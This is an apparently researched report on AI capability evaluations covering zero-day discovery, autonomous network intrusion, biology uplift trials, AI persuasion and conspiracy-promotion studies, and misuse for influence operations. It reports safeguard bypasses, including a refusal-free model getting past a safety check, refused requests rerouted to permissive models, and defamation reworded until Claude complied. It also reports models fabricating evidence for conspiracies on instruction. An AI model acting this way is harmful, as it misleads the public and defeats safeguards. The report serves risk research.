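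SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes independent tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, one of which covers facts known to only a handful of specialists. It also meaningfully helped experts with tasks that could serve good or bad purposes, though they still had to make up for its limited judgement.

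In SecureBio's most striking result, a version without refusals reliably found a way past a commercial safety check. The method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. Astra later became the first model to receive full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria for a response to the same kind of task. Expert reviewers had concerns about the response's efficiency and reliability, so it remained unclear whether it would work in practice.

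### Unknown flaws in software

Discovery by language models is much better established in software security than in biology. Security researchers call a previously unknown flaw a *zero-day*, because the people responsible for the software have had zero days to fix it. An *exploit* is a program or set of inputs that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. A model that finds a zero-day and writes a working exploit for it has discovered something new.

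Some high scores in this field don't involve discovering new flaws. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could turn 41 already public flaws into exploits, and it scored 100%. In one case, the model could not use the flaw it was given, but it recalled another published flaw in the same software and used that. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the score.

It therefore built a second test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on these problems, Astra also found and used two flaws outside the test. Nobody had reported them, so memory of a published account can't explain this result. OpenAI began reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers.

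Irregular, an outside company, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports 226 challenges on current software and devices. Each challenge had a goal that the testers could check, but they had planted no flaws and laid out no route for the model to follow.

| Predicted difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
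| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

A model could solve some challenges with a known flaw, so the 86 successes were not necessarily all discoveries. But Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so the browser flaw would not have been enough for a complete attack on an ordinary user. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

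A single flaw seldom gives an attacker control of a whole organisation, so evaluators also test models on simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest simulation that the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, had built. Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026.

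The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 78%, which would still be high for an attack at that price.

Three of the test's conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result shows that Astra can find its own way through an unfamiliar network, but given these conditions, it doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a defended company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations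 to revisit their risk assessments.

People can repair a newly found flaw or exploit it. Irregular is reporting Astra's findings to the organisations responsible for the affected products. An attacker with the same findings would have had new ways into widely used software. A test of a model's ability to find flaws can't show how people will use that ability.

Many zero-days are familiar kinds of mistakes in places where no one had looked, so a model that finds a new flaw has not necessarily found a new kind of flaw. This distinction may help to explain why Anthropic saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5, which did well on its security tests, could develop novel offensive capabilities. However, it makes little difference to the owner of a vulnerable system whether an attacker has invented a new technique.

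### Why biology is harder to test

Biology and software security differ most in how quickly someone can check an idea. A model looking for a software flaw can make many attempts and quickly find out whether each one worked, as it can in mathematics. It can use an isolated copy of the program, so thousands of failures are inexpensive and harm nobody.

Laboratory tests are much slower than software tests, and their results can be ambiguous. Suppose that 1 in 200 of a model's ideas works in either field. If a computer can test 1,000 software ideas in a day, it will find about five that work. A laboratory that needs two weeks for each test can do 26 in a year, which gives it only about a 12% chance of finding even one.

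Slow tests also deprive a model of feedback. Mythos 5.1 improved in the sequence test when it could study earlier attempts and their scores, but a model that proposes an untested idea has no scores to study. A quick experiment would expose the model's main weaknesses, which are optimistic plans and poor judgement about what is new.

For weapons, evaluators also face an ethical limit. Nobody should run the complete experiment, so they have to use substitutes, such as plans that experts judge on paper, harmless problems that require similar skills, or measurements that laboratories have already made for other purposes. Anthropic plans to retire one automated biology test partly because it might pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that would. Attackers aren't bound by the ethical limit, but they still need time, materials and practical skill.

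The evidence in biology is therefore weaker as well as less alarming. If a model produces no new threat, it may lack the ability, or the graders may have failed to recognise a correct answer. The history of mirror bacteria shows how the second could happen. All 43 experts who eventually published the danger were sceptical at first, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation. If a model had described the threat to them a few years earlier, they might well have given it a low score for feasibility.

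Esvelt suggests using threats that a few experts already know about but have kept private. These experts have already examined the answer, so nobody has to build anything during the test. One set of models would question the new model about many subjects to explore what a creative attacker might learn. Other models, each trained by the experts to recognise one secret, would then search the transcripts for it in a secure setting. If they found a match, they would alert the expert concerned, who could assess how far the model had got before its developer decided on safeguards.

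This method would reduce the risk of leading questions, because the models asking them would not have the answer. But experts would have to trust the system with information they had been unwilling to publish, and storing a model that can recognise a secret threat is itself dangerous. The method also could not detect a threat that no human expert had yet thought of.

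## Trials of whether models make known dangerous knowledge usable

Some dangerous methods have been public for years, but few people could carry them out. A language model might help more people do so without producing anything new, by finding the right document, explaining it and answering questions when something goes wrong. Researchers test this with uplift trials.

### How an uplift trial works

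In a typical biology trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a control group, which has only the internet, or to a group that also has a model. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, which resembles a step an attacker would have to complete.

The assignment has to be random because people who choose to use a model may differ from people who don't. If the most capable volunteers all chose the model, nobody could tell whether the model or their own ability had improved their results. The grading should also be blind, meaning that graders don't know which group produced each result, because a grader who expects models to help might score the model group too generously. The volunteers can't be blind, since they know whether they have a chatbot.

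Researchers often summarise the result as a risk ratio, a term from medicine in which "risk" here means the chance of success:

risk ratio = (share of the model group that succeeded) ÷ (share of the control group that succeeded)

If 30 of 100 bakers who use a model make a good meringue, and 20 of 100 who don't use one do, the risk ratio is 1.5. A 95% interval around this ratio is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the model may have made no difference.

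The first trials graded written plans. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of experts play would-be attackers, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The model made no measurable difference to how viable their plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers slightly at most, and the difference was too small to be conclusive.

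A year later, Anthropic ran a similar trial with stronger models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some groups could use a version of Claude that had no safeguards, and others worked without it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven AI companies and listed no such trial for the other six. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

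All these trials assessed only written work. A person can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out, so researchers also began running laboratory trials.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest such trial took place near Boston from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. A computer program assigned 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet group. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

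Staff taught the participants safety but no biology. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The team blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples, so the graders could not tell which group a sample came from.

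The team had decided in advance that its main measure would be success in all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%):

risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

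To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that access to a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a threefold improvement unlikely but is consistent with a doubling, no effect or a slight reduction in success. The analysis put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

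The outcome surprised most specialists. Biologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group, about 9 people, and 27% of the model group, about 21 people, to complete the sequence. The ratio they predicted (27 ÷ 12, or 2.25) is still inside the trial's interval, so the trial is much stronger evidence against their forecast of how many novices would succeed than against their forecast of how much models would help.

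The same forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. They thought the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

The model group made more partial progress, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met the standard among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because different kinds of people may have dropped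 out of each group. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with "some confidence" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was no large effect.

Many participants made little use of what the models could do. Two-fifths of the model group never sent a model a picture, although a photo of unhealthy cells might have helped it find the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

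Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discusses its limits in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. A trial like this measures the user's skill with the model as well as the model itself, so it may understate what a more practised user could achieve. Outsiders may also need months to build useful tools around a new model. On the other hand, participants avoided some obstacles that a real attacker would face, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous process.

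Trials of this size are also slow. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti suggests running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model.

### Wrong advice before the hands-on work

Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills no chatbot can teach, while others thought the 2025 models were not good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and the US research organisation RAND, looked for evidence in the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), concentrated on the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and decide how to join them.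 A language model should be most useful at this step because it takes only a computer.

The original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that most of the others had a sound plan and failed in the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

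| Stage of the DNA task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

At most 29 of the 56 people could have succeeded at the hands-on step, so the success rate at that step was up to 41% rather than 21%. The true rate for the whole group could be lower, since people who chose the wrong pieces might also have been clumsier in the laboratory.

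In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice about these choices. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. They found that people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about equally often. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a trial with newer models to find more uplift.

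That seems likely, but the size of the change is hard to predict. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so even with perfect advice on the computer-based step, many of them would still have failed at the next one. Newer models may also give better help during the hands-on work, which the reanalysis of the computer-based step did not measure.

### Tasks that need only a computer

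Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology problems that involved no laboratory work and found a much larger effect. They gave 57 people problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them.

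The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures appear to be odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the chances. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large gain, although about five in six answers given with models were wrong.

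On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them. Expert virologists without models averaged 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so this doesn't mean the novices had become better virologists.

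The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but a novice who can't recognise a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some participants had found its questions posted online, which may explain their higher score.

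Newer models have since moved much further ahead of the experts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the virology test. By 2026, such a score no longer helped to rule out danger, and the two trials show why it can't establish danger either. Models from the same period helped novices a great deal at a computer but gave them little or no measurable help in completing the laboratory sequence.

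The models' safeguards made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' trial. Almost 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. The public versions of those models therefore helped people with no training in biology, at least in answering questions.

### Small trials with staff and specialists

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a pilot trial from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

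Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A specialist also helped people who got stuck, so the control group may have done better than novices working alone would have. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper describes one more success in the control group but lists that group's total as rising from one to three.

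The team's observations are more useful than its numbers. In early practice runs, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told several volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model avoided this but slowed people down with long answers. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any benefit from the model will show. The trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates the risk that such a task will also be too hard for nearly everyone who has a model.

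A model could also help people with more expertise than novices. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no expertise in weapons. Each had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop it from working.

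| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview on its own | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than a control group of six who had only the internet. The comparisons between models are less certain. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three, and Opus 4.6 did worse than the older model it replaced.

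Nobody wrote a procedure that would work, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The average fell from 6.6 to 4.3, but this produced no more working procedures, because a single critical failure is enough to make a procedure fail. For the same reason, if models keep removing failures at a steady rate, trials could produce no working procedures for several model generations and then many at once.

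Even a perfect procedure would leave what Anthropic calls a "protocol-to-execution gap", because this work is difficult for experts too. No published trial has yet measured how much models help experienced biologists in the lab. Righetti thinks such trials are essential but harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

Specialists who separately tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic agreed that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One of them suggested that it may have seemed more helpful there because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

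### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as a baker's ability to tell by the feel of the whisk that egg whites are ready. Zhang and colleagues describe specialised expertise and tacit knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. If that barrier is high, a model that can only write and talk will help an attacker much less than you would expect from its test scores.

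Romero-Severson and colleagues hold that a lack of skill, rather than of knowledge, often stops an untrained person, and the laboratory results give this view some support. Participants in the Boston trial had eight weeks, a full laboratory and everything on the public web, but more than 90% of each group failed to complete the central tasks. Their preference for YouTube suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work.

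Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, counter that people use the term “tacit knowledge” too loosely. They distinguish three kinds: expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team whose members rely on one another. They also rank laboratory skills by how long a novice needs to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without, following a documented procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has described before takes years.

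Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. About 131,500 people received biology degrees in the United States in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter an international competition in engineering living things each year. On this view, a lack of laboratory experience delays an attacker but doesn't stop one.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that written guidance can convey much of what people call tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, but they did not have novices follow that guidance. The Boston trial tested whether novices could use models'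 guidance, though with a different virus, and most could not.

That trial supports each side on a different task. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half the internet group managed it. In the DNA task, many people failed at the computer stage, before they needed any manual skill. Most of those who got past that stage failed at the bench, as the tacit-knowledge view predicts.

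Practice time may explain part of the disagreement. The 39 sessions total 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, which is near the bottom of the range Jia and colleagues give for learning to follow a procedure. A patient attacker could practise for a year. The other main question is which skills a real attack requires. Jia and colleagues think the basic ones are enough, but nobody could test that claim with a full rehearsal, and publishing the evidence for it would be dangerous.

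### Five cases from real use

Trials show what volunteers can do, but they don't show what people with dangerous projects ask models for. Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse of its models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in biology. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own service.

| Case | What the user was working on | What Claude contributed |
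|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Filters blocked the application. Claude later edited other papers from the project. |
| 2 | Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis, from weaker models |
| 3 | A grant application to study how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A full draft in about an hour, including the central hypothesis |
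| 4 | A catalogue of animal venoms and software to design related molecules | Help with building both |
| 5 | Computer-based redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Help with the research and with progress reports |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. They were working scientists, and the same research could lead to vaccines, painkillers or early warning of a pandemic. The user in the third case proposed to study a change that weakens the virus. The researcher in the fourth said the goal was medicine, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse.

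The users' secrecy is ambiguous too. They hid their locations, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, so a scientist there with harmless aims would have had to hide theirs too. It is harder to dismiss the fact that the civilian applicants in the first case planned to do the work at a military institute, or that the researcher in the fifth told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in official reports. Even the scientists involved might not know the purpose of their research. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

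The cases don't show how much uplift Claude provided, because nobody knows how far these users would have got without it. They already had training and, in some cases, laboratories. Anthropic's view that Claude's help in the second case was limited is an estimate by its own investigators. The third case is the clearest example of saved labour, but it involved drafting an application in an hour, not doing the experiments.

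In the first case, the platform through which the researchers reached Claude responded to refusals by sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. A refusal may prevent little harm when another model will answer, and this affects any estimate of the risk that one model adds.

Anthropic's filters let through most of the work in the fourth and fifth cases, as designed, because they target information that would help novices make known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new molecules. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in such cases and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. It also looked at 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of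 them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the cases as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

### Public information that people cannot use

The control groups in these trials also provide evidence about novelty. The internet group in Boston had access to almost everything on the public web for eight weeks, but 71 of its 76 members could not complete the central tasks. Zhang and colleagues' novices without a model could search until the time limits, and got about 5% of their answers right. The material was public, but these people could not find it, understand it or use it.

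One of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests which of these problems a model solves. In a long design task about viruses, the team gave every participant the key published paper. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, making this the only one of the eight test sets on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues think this was because participants only had to read the paper, not search for it. If so, part of the benefit on the other tests came from helping people find the right source. The result is hard to interpret, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. In the team's analysis of participants' answers, people with models also corrected major errors more often, which points to another benefit.

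Neither kind of help requires a model to produce new information. Novices with models did several times better than novices with a search engine at finding, choosing and checking information, so the premise that rearranged public material adds no risk is doubtful for any stage of an attack that consists of these tasks. For laboratory work, the premise has only weak support so far. The best trial found no clear benefit from models, but it could not rule out a doubling in performance, and the models it tested gave wrong advice that newer versions no longer give.

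## New misinformation and abusive text

A model can produce new and harmful false stories and insults just by recombining familiar material, because they don't depend on a series of steps working. In the Boston laboratory trial, by contrast, most of the novices failed because at least one step of their work went wrong.

A language model can produce new misinformation or abuse in three ways. It can invent a claim, such as a story that a bakery's meringues poisoned a dozen children. It can reword an old rumour about the bakery a hundred times, so that a hundred customers seem to be complaining. Or it can tailor a text to one person, for example by warning a parent whose child has an egg allergy, or by building an insult around details of the baker's life. The difference matters for defence because software that detects rewordings of a known rumour can't detect a new one.

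### What makes a model persuasive

The early experiments used short texts by GPT-3, a model from 2020. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people accurate and false tweets, some by Twitter users and some by GPT-3. The participants could not tell which tweets came from the model, and its false tweets were more convincing than the human ones. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024) found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. When people edited the prompts and picked the best results, the articles were on average at least as persuasive as the real propaganda.

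Later experiments let people talk to the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The model tried to win each person over to a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the team compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

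persuasive effect = (average agreement after the conversation) − (average agreement in the control group)

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The team also measured what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
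|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Information about the user increased persuasiveness least, although many people fear personalised propaganda most. Using the second model to pick among drafts made the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size without a large company's permission or safeguards.

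The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But accuracy often fell. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

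The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Making up facts may simply be an easy way for a model to include more claims.

Speed and volume also explain why models persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for cash prizes. The models' persuasive effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters' and 8.2 points larger than ordinary people's. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly.

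The team then limited a model to human length and speed, and coached the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said. The two sides tied, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from delivering more information, and there is no sign that they found arguments nobody had thought of. The advantage also extends to people's actions. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

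### Persuading people of something false

Many political positions are matters of opinion, so those experiments don't show whether models can persuade people of things that are untrue. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. 91% of the theories were false, according to the team's automated check.

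A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, so arguing for the truth gave the model no clear advantage. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, was about as persuasive in both directions and almost never refused to argue for a theory.

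Participants who heard the case for a theory rated how much new information they had learned at 6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for those who heard the case against. Some of this information was new to them because the model had made it up. About a quarter of the checkable claims that the unsafeguarded model made in support of the theories were plainly false.

Costello and colleagues then tried four leading models of early 2026, with permission to invent evidence.

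| Model, when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief, in points | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can evidently train a capable model not to comply. Of the three models that complied, Claude lied least and persuaded at least as well as the others.

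A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments also helped, cutting GPT-4o's effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 when it argued for a theory and barely changing its effect when it argued against one. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But a model can mislead with true statements, by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a link. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under this instruction, belief in the theory rose by about five points.

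After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants in the experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start. Few people outside an experiment get a correction that quick and thorough. Participants were also much more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. Arguing for a theory had little effect on their willingness to share posts that supported it, while arguing against one made them far less willing.

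### Influence operations in 2026

Researchers pay study participants to read or talk, but propagandists have to find an audience. Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse of its models, which described the five biology cases, also covers nine influence operations. These are deceptive efforts to sway opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to 6.

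| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | What Claude helped to produce | Reach (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | Rewritten news, invented dossiers and software to run fake accounts | 2 |
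| Editorial work for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast text | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned campaigns | Plans, invented personas and posts | 3 |
| Fake news for supporters of a Bangladeshi opposition party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| Campaign by an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Messages in a real activist's name | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
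| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for a UN session and files on critics | 3 |

Most of the content drew little or no response from real people, partly because Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience. The content spread most widely through channels that already had audiences, such as the radio station and the Russian state outlets. Anthropic can't follow text once it leaves its service, so these ratings describe where content appeared, not whether anyone believed it.

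In many of the cases, Claude mainly contributed wording. The Kenyan operator had already decided on the message and wanted fifty tweets that sounded spontaneous. The French agency's system took journalists' real articles and rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. But the Bangladeshi operator needed a constant supply of new claims, and used a program that requested headlines and invented stories in fixed batches. One Russian operator had Claude draft claims, which Claude flagged as unverified, and then told it to drop the warnings.

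The exile campaign tailored its text to individuals. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. More than 30 of these contacts received an invented news headline.

Claude refused some requests. In the Central African operation, the operator wanted it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude would not, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.

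### Abusive text

Early research on abuse looked at models that produced it without being asked. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had several models complete them and scored the results for toxicity with an automatic classifier. GPT-2 completed each opening 25 times, and for about half of the harmless openings, at least one completion was toxic. The team also found toxic pages in GPT-2's training data, so the model had many examples of abuse to recombine.

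*ToxiGen* (2022), by Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, showed that machine-written hate could be hard for classifiers to detect. The team used GPT-3 to write roughly 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. For some of these, they steered GPT-3 towards statements that a hate-speech classifier would misjudge. About 98% of the statements contained no slurs or swearing, and classifiers that relied on such words missed many of the hateful ones. Human reviewers did much better, recognising about 95% of the hateful statements in a sample as hate speech.

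Chatbot training now suppresses much of this, though emergent misalignment can bring hostility back. Recent models also still write abuse when a user gets past their refusals. The HarmProfile study found this with hate speech on 100 new topics. None of these studies had a real victim. Abuse of a named person draws on facts about that person, which the model can get from the user or from a search.

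Anthropic's report contains several examples. The operators of the Malaysian platform used Claude to write dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude looked for evidence to support the allegations and found none. It balked at one document, which it recognised as political defamation, so the operators toned down their wording and continued. In a separate surveillance case, a user in China planned mass complaints and bot campaigns against Uyghur journalists abroad. One of the Iranian campaigns produced material attacking the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority.

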